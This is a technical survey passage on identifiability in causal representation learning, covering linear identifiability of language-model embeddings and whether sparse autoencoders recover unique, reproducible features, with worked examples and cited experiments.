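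The data do not fully meet the theorems' assumptions. Many theorems require an intervention on every latent variable, but *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that real experiments usually perturb only a small subset of genes, because perturbing all of them is too expensive or technically impossible. The mechanisms of many latent variables therefore never change. The paper instead aims only to separate the factors that respond to perturbations from those that don't. Disabling one gene may also affect several latent variables, since a gene may belong to several programs.

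Evaluation is harder here than in the light tunnel because nobody knows the true gene programs. Researchers instead test whether a model predicts the effects of perturbations absent from its training data. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports better predictions of this kind from a model of how hidden cellular programs change over time. The paper presents these results as a sign that its identifiability theory remains informative when the assumptions hold only approximately.

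That inference is weak because scrambling the latent variables doesn't change any of the model's predictions, even for new perturbations, if we rewrite the mechanisms and the perturbations' effects in the new coordinates. Accurate predictions therefore support using the model to choose the next experiment, but not naming one of its coordinates after a biological process.

Testing predictions can still rule out some causal models. A new gene perturbation could distinguish between two models that fit all the earlier perturbations, just as disconnecting the sensor would in the lamp example. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a model if rival models would have predicted something else.

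### Learned variables as measurements

Before 2025, the evidence that the methods help with other tasks was mixed. The large experiment by Locatello and colleagues did not find that disentanglement reliably reduced the number of labels needed, while several later studies reported that models with causal structure performed better when conditions changed. Chen and colleagues caution that when the true causes are unknown, we can't tell whether such gains come from finding the causal factors or from correlations that are useful for the task.

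In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore propose treating a learned coordinate as a measurement of a latent variable. Like a thermometer reading, the coordinate should depend only on the quantity of interest. How good the measurement must be depends on the task. If we want to adjust for the lamp's brightness when estimating the effect of something else, any invertible function of the brightness can be enough. If we want to know how much brighter the lamp becomes, we also need to know the units.

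They argue that the usual scores can be misleading when the true variables affect one another. In the lamp example with the steadier power supply, brightness equals position plus noise with a variance of 1/4, and position has variance 1. A coordinate that contains only position predicts brightness with an R² of 1/1.25 = 0.8, so this high score does not show that the coordinate also encodes brightness separately.

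Average correlation has a similar problem because it can be high even when each coordinate blends several variables. If two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.9, their sum has a correlation of 0.97 with each. Yao and colleagues overstate the problem when they claim that blended variables can reach a perfect score in their example.

Their alternative, T-MEX, checks whether a coordinate depends on a true variable when all the other true variables are held fixed. For example, a coordinate that measures position should not vary with brightness among photographs with the same position. T-MEX counts how often test results differ from the expected pattern, so lower scores are better. In a simulation, a well-trained model scored 0.12, even though its coordinate for the first variable predicted the other two with R² scores of 0.75 and 0.80. The researchers then deliberately mixed those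 two variables into the coordinate. The R² scores fell to 0.54 and 0.66, wrongly suggesting better separation, while T-MEX rose to 2, correctly indicating two unwanted dependencies. Higher T-MEX scores were also associated with larger errors in an estimated causal effect.

Yao and colleagues then tested the score on real videos of ants, some of which had been randomly exposed to a treatment. The task was to estimate the treatment's effect on grooming by classifying individual frames. Even an accurate classifier can get this effect wrong. Suppose that ants in both groups groom in 20% of frames, and a classifier's only errors are labeling 5% of the treated ants' non-grooming frames as grooming. It is at least 96% accurate in each group, but it labels 24% of treated frames and 20% of untreated frames as grooming, which suggests an effect that doesn't exist.

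Among those of the 2,400 models with an accuracy above 80%, models whose output depended on the treatment even after accounting for true grooming had larger errors in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047). This is evidence from real measurements that such dependence in a learned variable matters for a causal task. But the classifiers were trained with labels, and T-MEX requires true values of the variables, so the result does not show that unsupervised methods can find suitable variables.

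### Finite data and imperfect models

Identifiability theorems usually assume infinite data and a model that fits perfectly, and often noiseless, invertible mixing. Buchholz and Schölkopf give a bound for near-isometries that tolerates small violations, but they note that few such robustness results exist for representation learning.

Choosing the number of latent variables is another problem. Gamella and colleagues gave the contrastive and multiview methods five latent dimensions, the correct number for the tunnel, but nobody knows the correct number for a cell. A researcher can allow extra coordinates and compare only those that best match the true variables, as one of the measures in *CausalVerse* does. But this requires knowing the true variables, and extra coordinates make a good match by chance more likely.

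Theory for finite data has begun with linear models. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for recovering the variables, the graph and the intervention targets when each intervention may affect several variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam know of only one earlier study with error bounds for noiseless linear mixing and unknown interventions. Its bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

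Lee and colleagues' approach also needs far fewer environments than interventions on single variables, which in the worst case require as many environments as there are latent variables. Their approach requires that, for any two variables, some environment targets the first but not the second, and another targets the second but not the first. Four environments are enough for six variables, because we can target each variable in a different pair of environments, and thirteen are enough for 1,000 variables.

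The learner doesn't have to know which latent variables each intervention targets, which makes the result attractive for experiments that perturb several genes at once. But the interventions must fix the targeted variables at a constant value. The theorem also requires observational data and two levels of noise, with each variable's noise variance changing by a different ratio. It assumes linear mixing without measurement noise, so it would not cover the tunnel's flickering light and rotating polarizers.

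## Do trained networks already recover hidden variables up to a linear map?

The methods in the previous sections use training objectives designed to recover latent variables. Ordinary classifiers and language models learn only to predict a label or the next piece of text. If two such models make the same predictions, their last hidden layers usually differ only by an invertible linear map. This result only relates the two models to each other, so we need further assumptions to conclude that either one has found the causes of its data.

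### From equal predictions to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a possible next token (a word or part of a word). The embedding f(x) is the last hidden layer, a vector of M numbers. The unembedding g(y) is a learned vector for token y, and the dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. GPT-2, GPT-3 and most image classifiers have this form.

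The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference token y₀ and subtract its log-probability from that of another token. Z(x) cancels, which leaves log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x).
2. Take a second model, f′ and g′, that makes the same predictions. The left-hand side is the same for both models, so (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).
3. Do this for M different tokens, and make the difference vectors the columns of two square matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
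4. If L and L′ are invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. This matrix is the same for every input.

The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It needs at least M + 1 possible outputs, so a classifier with ten classes and a 64-dimensional last layer cannot meet it. Language models usually have many more tokens than dimensions. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because randomly initialised vectors are almost never linearly dependent.

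The proof resembles the one for time-contrastive learning, where comparing two segments cancels the unknown effect of the mixing function. That comparison leaves functions of the latent variables, but this proof involves no latent variables. Roeder and colleagues note that an earlier nonlinear ICA theorem recovers the true latent variables up to an affine map, but only under the added assumption that the data are an invertible function of them.

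### What the linear map preserves

Suppose a model has three possible next tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and a two-dimensional embedding. Its difference vectors, relative to "maybe", are (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", so the embedding is the log-odds of "yes" and "no" against "maybe". A second model gives the same log-odds but has difference vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the log-odds after some sentence are 2 and 1, the first model's embedding is (2, 1) and the second's is (1, 1). In general, if the first model's embedding is f = (f₁, f₂), the second's is f′ = (f₁ − f₂, f₂).

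As with the affine class in the first section, a linear classifier for one model can be converted into one for the other. If a linear probe (a classifier based on a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates) detects French text in one model, relations such as f₁ = f′₁ + f′₂ let us rewrite it as an equally accurate probe for the other.

The same neuron can represent different things in equivalent models. The first neuron compares "yes" with "maybe" in one model and "yes" with "no" in the other. The angle between two inputs' embeddings can also differ. In the first model the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but in the second the same inputs have embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are 135 degrees apart. The cosine similarity between two features therefore depends on which of the equivalent models we trained.

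The theorem also doesn't single out any directions as features. If an embedding in one model is a weighted sum of a few atoms, the corresponding embedding in the other model is a sum of the transformed atoms with the same weights. Sparsity could therefore distinguish some directions from others, under conditions that the next section describes.

### Agreement between trained networks

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach this limit. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two representations that correlate most strongly. An average correlation of 1 means the representations are linearly related.

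In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional embedding, a network with the same architecture as the models generated the labels, so the models could fit the data exactly. Two models with different random starting points became almost perfectly aligned after about 4,000 training steps. On small photographs, the similarity between networks rose with the length of training, the amount of data and the number of hidden units.

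They also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last hidden layers were much more alike than any of three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, though it does not strictly apply because the four models have different dimensions and make different predictions.

The theorem doesn't cover the earlier layers, where researchers often train sparse autoencoders. A network can transform an inner layer by any invertible function if the next layer undoes it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) presents a result that inner layers can be recovered approximately, up to rigid transformations such as rotations. The approximation error depends on how much the rest of the network stretches or shrinks distances, much as the bound of Buchholz and Schölkopf depends on how close a mixing function is to an isometry.

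### Unused directions in the embedding

If we add a third embedding coordinate to the yes-no-maybe model and set all three token vectors to zero in that coordinate, we can store the length of the sentence there, or any other function of the text, without changing any predictions. The diversity condition excludes such cases.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped the condition and described exactly what can still be identified. They project embeddings and unembeddings onto the subspaces that contribute to the dot products. Two models make the same predictions if and only if matching invertible linear maps relate these projections. The models' embeddings can differ in dimension, but the relevant subspaces must have the same dimension. Outside those subspaces, an embedding can be distorted in any way without changing the predictions.

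They used this result to explain why different language models have similar linear structure. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the subspace that affects predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when

log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

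for every text s and some fixed β other than zero. This equation contains only predictions, so if it holds for one model, it holds for every equivalent model. But the complete vectors need not be parallel, because their other components are arbitrary.

A similar argument applies to some linear probes. Suppose that appending "Is the text written in English?" to a text transforms its embedding by an affine map. A linear probe on the original text's embedding can then predict how the model would answer. Marconato and colleagues prove that if the directions involved all affect predictions, either every equivalent model has this property or none does.

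Published plots of real models show more parallelism than the theory requires. These plots apply principal component analysis to the complete vectors, so large distortions in the unused directions would hide the parallelism. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours models with small distortions. They offer no experiment to decide between these explanations.

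Their theory also doesn't specify what a direction means. Two pairs of random character strings could also have parallel differences if the model's predictions had the right symmetry. The theorem can explain why models share a linear property, but not why that property matches a human concept.

### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and models whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different embeddings. Suppose two models almost always answer "yes" to sentences A and B. For both sentences, the first model gives "no" log-odds of −20 and "maybe" log-odds of −30, relative to "yes". The second model gives the same values for A but swaps them for B. The probabilities of "no" and "maybe" are each at most about two in a billion, so the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions for B, the kind of error that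 next-token training reduces, is only about 0.00000002. Yet if the log-odds are the embeddings, the first model represents both sentences by the same point and the second represents them by two different points, so no linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) contains a related construction in which terms of the KL divergence between two models approach zero as a scale factor grows. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, later analysis can still recover a form of near-identifiability by using a different distance between predictions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) addresses the same question using logits.

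The four-step proof shows why logits help. If the two models' logits differ by at most δ for every token, each entry of Lᵀf(x) − L′ᵀf′(x) is at most 2δ in size. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives

‖f(x) − Af′(x)‖ ≤ 2δ√M / σ

where σ is the smallest singular value of L, which is close to zero when the token differences are almost linearly dependent. Diversity in the strict sense is therefore not enough for a useful bound. A small δ is also hard to ensure, since training puts little pressure on the logits of very unlikely tokens.

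*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that if two language models have nearly equal logits, and the logits stay close when an input is slightly perturbed, then the models respond in nearly the same way to small changes in each input token. The proof also assumes, among other things, that a token's influence decreases with distance. The theorem compares the models' overall responses, so it does not identify features in their inner layers.

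### From embeddings to the causes of text

To connect embeddings with causes, we need a model of how the data arose. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete hidden concepts c, such as topic or mood, generate both the text so far and the next token:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), summed over all combinations of concept values

The concepts may cause one another in any acyclic pattern, but the formula implies that the text so far affects the next token only through the concepts. Predicting the second half of a surname from the first would therefore require the concepts to include the surname itself.

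Liu and colleagues conclude that

f(x) ≈ A q(x) + b

where q(x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values given the text. Apart from the diversity condition, the approximation relies on three assumptions:

- The text and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- By itself, a token says little about the concepts, so replacing one token with another hardly changes their distribution.
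- Once the text is known, the choice of next token hardly changes the log-probabilities of the concepts.

The second assumption makes the error small, but it also shrinks the differences used to construct A. The theorem doesn't bound the error relative to A q(x), so we can't easily tell how much of a real embedding the formula explains.

This A is generally not invertible, unlike the matrix in Roeder and colleagues' theorem. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while an embedding may have a few thousand dimensions. So although the embedding is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities, we can't recover all of them from it. A linear probe can read one concept only if A also preserves that concept's contribution.

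In simulations with random causal graphs, Liu and colleagues found that linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. This supports the assumption that the data nearly determine the concepts. For real language models, they used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one yes-or-no concept. They computed the direction between the two embeddings in each pair and trained a linear classifier for each concept. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, each classifier's weights aligned much more closely with its own concept's direction than with the others.

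This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the directions and the classifiers came from the same pairs. A classifier that separates two groups of points usually has weights that point roughly from one group to the other, whether or not the concepts generated the text.

They also trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of Pythia models and looked for the feature that best matched each classifier's output. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four. A linear map to concepts may therefore exist even if a sparse autoencoder doesn't find the concepts individually, though the comparison assumes the classifier's output is correct.

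### Linear recovery followed by sparse coding

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) proposes to close this gap by combining two bodies of theory. It starts from a theorem by Reizinger and others about image classifiers. The theorem states that the embedding is a linear function of the latent variables if those variables lie on a sphere and form clusters that correspond to the classes, and if training finds the best possible solution.

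Sparse coding would then separate the variables. Suppose the embedding is y = Φz, where z contains N latent variables of which at most K are active at once. If Φ is known, theory guarantees recovery with high probability when the embedding has more than about K log(N/K) dimensions, up to a constant factor. With 100,000 variables and 50 active at a time, K log(N/K) is about 380. In practice researchers must also learn Φ, which requires further conditions. Since nobody knows the true variables, Klindt and colleagues would judge the result by how interpretable the features are.

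The two theories are not yet compatible. The theorem on classifiers assumes that the latent variables are dense rather than sparse and that there are as many of them as embedding dimensions, which excludes superposition. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Until someone proves linear recovery under superposition, sparse coding relies on an assumption about y that the theorem does not justify.

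They tested one consequence of linearity, that the embedding of an image with two objects should be close to the sum of the embeddings of each object alone. Ten examples, such as an elephant and a pink ball, supported this for an image network's embeddings (p < 10⁻⁵) but not for the pixels themselves (p ≈ 0.88). But a sum can't be the whole representation, because adding vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same result for a blue triangle with a red square as for a red triangle with a blue square.

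### Causes of the data and variables of the network

Klindt and colleagues also note that many researchers find it controversial to assume that true latent variables generated the data. Even where such variables exist, they may differ from the quantities a network computes with, which are the other possible target of interpretability research.

Suppose a network is given two random digits and has to output whether their sum is at least 10. The two digits are the causes of the input. One network adds them and compares the sum with 10. Another subtracts the second digit from 10 and checks whether the first digit is at least as large as the result. Given 7 and 5, the first network computes 12, while the second computes 5 and compares it with 7. If both networks give the same probabilities, the theorem of Roeder and colleagues implies that their final embeddings are linearly related. But their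 intermediate variables differ, and which method each network uses can't be determined from the data or the predictions.

A layer can also preserve causes that the network never uses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Let the input be x = Dz plus noise, where z is a sparse vector of causes. Multiplying x by a weight matrix W, even a random one, gives WDz plus transformed noise, which is still a sparse combination of the same causes, along new directions. If a sparse autoencoder recovers z from this layer, it has found causes of the data, but no variable that the network learned to compute.

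### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with models at their random starting weights and with versions whose weights they replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they replaced a trained model's input with fresh noise at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector.

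To score the features automatically, a language model wrote a description of each of 100 features per autoencoder from text examples that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples really activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks were similar across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In smaller models such as the 70-million-parameter one, random networks scored lower than trained ones. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also often similar between trained and random networks.

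Heap and colleagues found that features in trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those features were more abstract. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. A wide spread doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, though, because the control's features also had a wide spread even though they could not be described better than chance.

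These results are compatible with partial success at finding the causes of text. The random networks preserved information about which words occurred, and the autoencoders found it. But words are observed, so finding a feature for a word does not show that the method can find a hidden cause such as the writer's mood. Some of the sparse structure may not come from the text. In toy experiments, sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs of random networks with few active features even when the inputs were Gaussian noise.

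A random transformer has learned no variables to compute with, so a high average description score cannot show that an autoencoder has found any. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that features from trained models are meaningless. They cite a chess study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. A feature that appears only after training is a better candidate for a learned variable. But training can create features that later layers ignore, so researchers still have to intervene on a feature to find out whether the network uses it.

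## When are sparse features unique, and do sparse autoencoders find the same ones twice?

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few atoms of a learned dictionary. If a different dictionary fits the activations equally well, or the same dictionary allows several equally sparse codes, we can't tell from the fit which features the network represents. Mathematicians have proved conditions under which sparse solutions are unique, and interpretability researchers have tested whether training an autoencoder twice gives the same solution.

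### Three atoms in a plane

Suppose first that we already know the dictionary and only want to find the code. Take three unit atoms in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, 0.87)

The second atom is the sum of the other two, so an activation equal to d₂ could mean that feature 2 is active alone or that features 1 and 3 are active together. Both codes rebuild the activation perfectly. The sparsity penalty is 1 for the first code and 2 for the second, so training a sparse autoencoder would favor feature 2, even if the network had combined features 1 and 3.

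Let k be the largest number of atoms that may be active at once. The spark condition requires that two different codes with at most k active atoms never give the same activation. Subtracting one such code from the other leaves at most 2k nonzero coefficients, so the condition holds exactly when every set of up to 2k atoms is linearly independent. In our example, any two atoms are linearly independent but the three together are not, so the condition holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2.

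Checking every set of atoms quickly becomes impossible, since a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. Mutual coherence, written μ, is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute dot product between two different unit atoms. If (2k − 1)μ < 1, the atoms overlap too little for any 2k of them to be linearly dependent. In the example, μ = 0.5, which again allows only k = 1.

This test is too strict for most sparse autoencoders. By the Welch bound, any 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute dot product of at least 0.033. Coherence can therefore guarantee unique codes only up to 15 active atoms, but researchers often allow 40 or more.

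Real reconstructions also have errors, so it isn't enough for atoms to be independent if they are nearly dependent. The restricted isometry property deals with this. It requires that, for every sufficiently sparse code z and dictionary D,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

so the activation has about the same length as its code. If this holds for codes with 2k active atoms, and two k-sparse codes both rebuild an activation to within ε, the codes can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For pairs of atoms in the example δ = 0.5, so two one-atom codes differ by at most 2.8ε. For all three atoms δ = 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

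### An unknown dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. At best, the data determine the dictionary up to permutation and rescaling.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse data can determine a dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms. Suppose the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the data contain enough samples of every combination of k atoms. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with k-sparse codes must match the true one up to order and scale, even if it isn't assumed to satisfy the spark condition itself.

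With k = 2, the argument runs as follows:

1. Activations in which atoms 1 and 2 are active all lie in one plane.
2. A rival dictionary has a limited number of pairs of atoms. With enough samples from the plane, some pair must encode at least two independent samples, so that pair spans the same plane.
3. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in a line, the direction of atom 1. The rival dictionary has to reproduce all these planes and the way they meet, which forces it to have an atom in the same direction.

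The three atoms at 0, 60 and 120 degrees show why the spark condition matters. Each pair spans the whole plane, so the spans of any two pairs intersect in that plane rather than in a line, and we learn nothing about individual atoms from the intersection.

The number of samples this proof requires grows very quickly. With nine atoms and three active at a time, there are 84 possible triples, and the theorem uses 3 × 84² = 21,168 samples. If the coefficients are random, four samples of each triple are enough, for a total of 336.

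Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that not every combination of atoms has to occur. It is enough, in their main theorem, that every atom appears in the same number of combinations and that the combinations containing a given atom have only that atom in common. For example, arrange the nine atoms in a square:

| | | |
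|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

If nine atoms are arranged in a three-by-three grid and the only triples that occur are its rows and columns, each atom is still the only one shared by its row and its column. Six triples with 169 suitable samples each, 1,014 in total, determine the dictionary. Overlaps between sets of unchanged variables separated the latent variables in paired photographs in much the same way.

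Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem can also apply to a dictionary that violates the spark condition. Their example adds a sixth atom, e₁ + e₃ + e₅, to the five coordinate directions e₁ to e₅ in five dimensions. The activation e₁ + e₃ then has a second two-atom code, the sixth atom minus e₅. But if the six atoms are arranged in a circle and only neighbours are active together, e₁ and e₃ never occur as a pair. This ambiguity then does not arise in the data, and the data determine the dictionary.

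Their result allows for noise, and the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to the noise. It also partly covers dictionaries that are too large. In the square, where each atom belongs to two combinations, each surplus atom can cause at most one true atom to be missed, so a learned dictionary of 11 atoms must contain at least seven of the nine true ones, up to noise. With 18 atoms, twice the true number, the result no longer guarantees that the dictionary contains any true atoms.

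None of these sample counts is realistic for a language model. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, even Garfinkle and Hillar's lower count exceeds 10⁹⁶ activations. The counts are sufficient but not necessary, so smaller data sets may also determine the dictionary, though these theorems don't prove it. They also don't provide a practical way to find it. In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright presented a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both the dictionary and the codes when the codes are sparse, and later work on sparse autoencoders builds on results of this kind.

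### More features than dimensions

Most theorems in causal representation learning assume an invertible mixing function. For smooth functions this requires at least as many observed dimensions as latent variables, which rules out superposition.

Sparsity avoids this limit because the mixing only has to be invertible on sparse codes. No linear map from 4,096 coefficients to 768 numbers can give every code a different output. But Garfinkle and Hillar show that almost every dictionary, however many atoms it has, satisfies the spark condition if there are at least twice as many dimensions as active atoms. For 40 active atoms, 80 dimensions are enough. This sparsity limits how many features are active for one input, unlike mechanism sparsity, which limits how many causal influences connect the variables.

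The result is weaker in practice than it sounds. "Almost every" refers to dictionaries drawn at random, so the result may not cover a trained dictionary. The atoms of a trained dictionary may also be so close to linearly dependent that ordinary reconstruction errors make the codes ambiguous.

### Theorems about the autoencoders themselves

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) applied the uniqueness theorem of Hillar and Sommer to TopK autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, rather than using a sparsity penalty, so its codes are always k-sparse. Suppose it also reconstructs the data perfectly and has a round-trip property: decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. Two different k-sparse codes then cannot give the same activation, so the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, and two such autoencoders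 trained on enough data must agree.

The argument's weak point is its claim that training encourages all of this. Training minimises reconstruction error on real activations, but that error never reaches zero, and training does not test the round trip on codes that don't occur. The version published a year later, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), describes the argument more modestly as applying to an idealised setting.

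In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly studied the optimal solution for a simplified autoencoder that has no bias terms or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. When the true features have the symmetrical arrangements seen in small models of superposition, an optimal encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero.

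When three features point 120 degrees apart and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder's reading for the first is 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3. Its readings for the other two are zero, so it misses two active features. If features are so sparse that two are almost never active together, they do not interfere and the optimal encoder recovers them. This solution is unique up to order if there are as many atoms as true features.

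That theorem requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, which excludes the atoms at 0 and 60 degrees. This requirement also limits how much superposition the theorem can cover, because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy it. In 768 dimensions, the limit is 1,536 features, fewer than researchers usually look for.

Training may not reach the optimum even when it is unique. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the training algorithm in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. Their algorithm adjusts each unit's bias during training to control how often the unit is active. They prove that it recovers all the features if the data follow their statistical model, in which each activation is a sparse sum of unknown features with nonnegative coefficients. They describe this as the first such guarantee for training a sparse autoencoder. A practical variant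 assigns different target frequencies to different groups of units. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they report that it learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with. Training on differences between paired activations can also provide guarantees, as a later section discusses.

### One dictionary, different codes

Two runs that learn the same dictionary may still encode the same activation with different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) formalize this as an impossibility theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They construct a dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional space, so that several sets of k atoms span the same space. With k = 2, for example, the dictionary can have atoms at 0 and 90 degrees and two more in between. One encoder can use the first two atoms to reconstruct every activation, and another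 can use the other two. Both encoders are continuous and have the same reconstruction error, but they activate different features.

The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, not that training produces them. A dictionary confined to 40 dimensions could not reconstruct real activations well. To find out whether a trained dictionary has a milder form of the problem, we need to examine how close its atoms are to being linearly dependent (its conditioning).

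Nelson and colleagues cannot check every set of atoms, so they propose an approximate restricted isometry property. It requires the isometry inequality to hold for combinations of atoms that are each active for at least one of two independently drawn inputs. Combinations that the data never produce don't matter, as in the example with six atoms in a circle.

Nelson and colleagues then consider two autoencoders that satisfy this condition and reconstruct activations with a small error. For each atom, some pairs of inputs must share that atom and no other, and the coefficients must vary enough. Under these assumptions, the two autoencoders' dictionaries and codes approximately agree, up to the order and sign of the atoms, and the disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The researchers later checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, found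 that their original assumption about varying coefficients was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

Their identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) makes two changes to TopK. It keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative, and it adds a penalty for poor conditioning. A second version, iSAE-ME, also computes the code in five steps instead of one. They trained each version several times on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time:

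| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between matched atoms | Overlap of active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. A value of 0.398 means two TopK runs share about 23 of the 40 atoms active in each for a typical input, even though their dictionaries look fairly similar. Two iSAE runs share about 28.

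Neither new version beats TopK on all three measures. iSAE is more stable but has a larger reconstruction error, while iSAE-ME has the smallest error but less overlap than TopK. Most of the gain in stability came from allowing negative coefficients. Adding the conditioning penalty reduced the overlap on Pythia from 0.631 to 0.526 but increased it on activations from an image model.

The measure behind the penalty is also an imperfect check of the theorem's condition. It averages the squared deviations from 1 of the eigenvalues of DᵀD for the chosen atoms. One exact linear dependence among 80 atoms adds only 1/80 to this average but is enough to make codes ambiguous.

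### Retraining with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much a dictionary depends on the random starting weights. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 atoms, on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the atoms one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions, which detect a feature, and once for the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation.

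Paulo and Belrose counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of atoms were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched atoms were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model using that description could predict its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. A researcher who trains only once may therefore miss features that another run would find.

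Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 atoms on Pythia-160M and reported a consistency of 0.80. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the average atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026).

| Experiment | Activations | Atoms | Measure of agreement | Result |
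|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,000 | Share of atoms with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,000 | Same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,000 | Share of atoms with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,000 | Average decoder cosine after matching | 0.80 |
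| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 12 | 4,000 | Average decoder cosine after matching | 0.81 |

The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

The figures of 30% and 0.80 measure different things, because an average cosine includes partial matches that a threshold counts as missing. For example, if 60% of atoms have a match with a cosine of 0.95 and the other 40% have a best match of 0.575, the average cosine is 0.80, but only 60% of the atoms pass a cut-off of 0.7.

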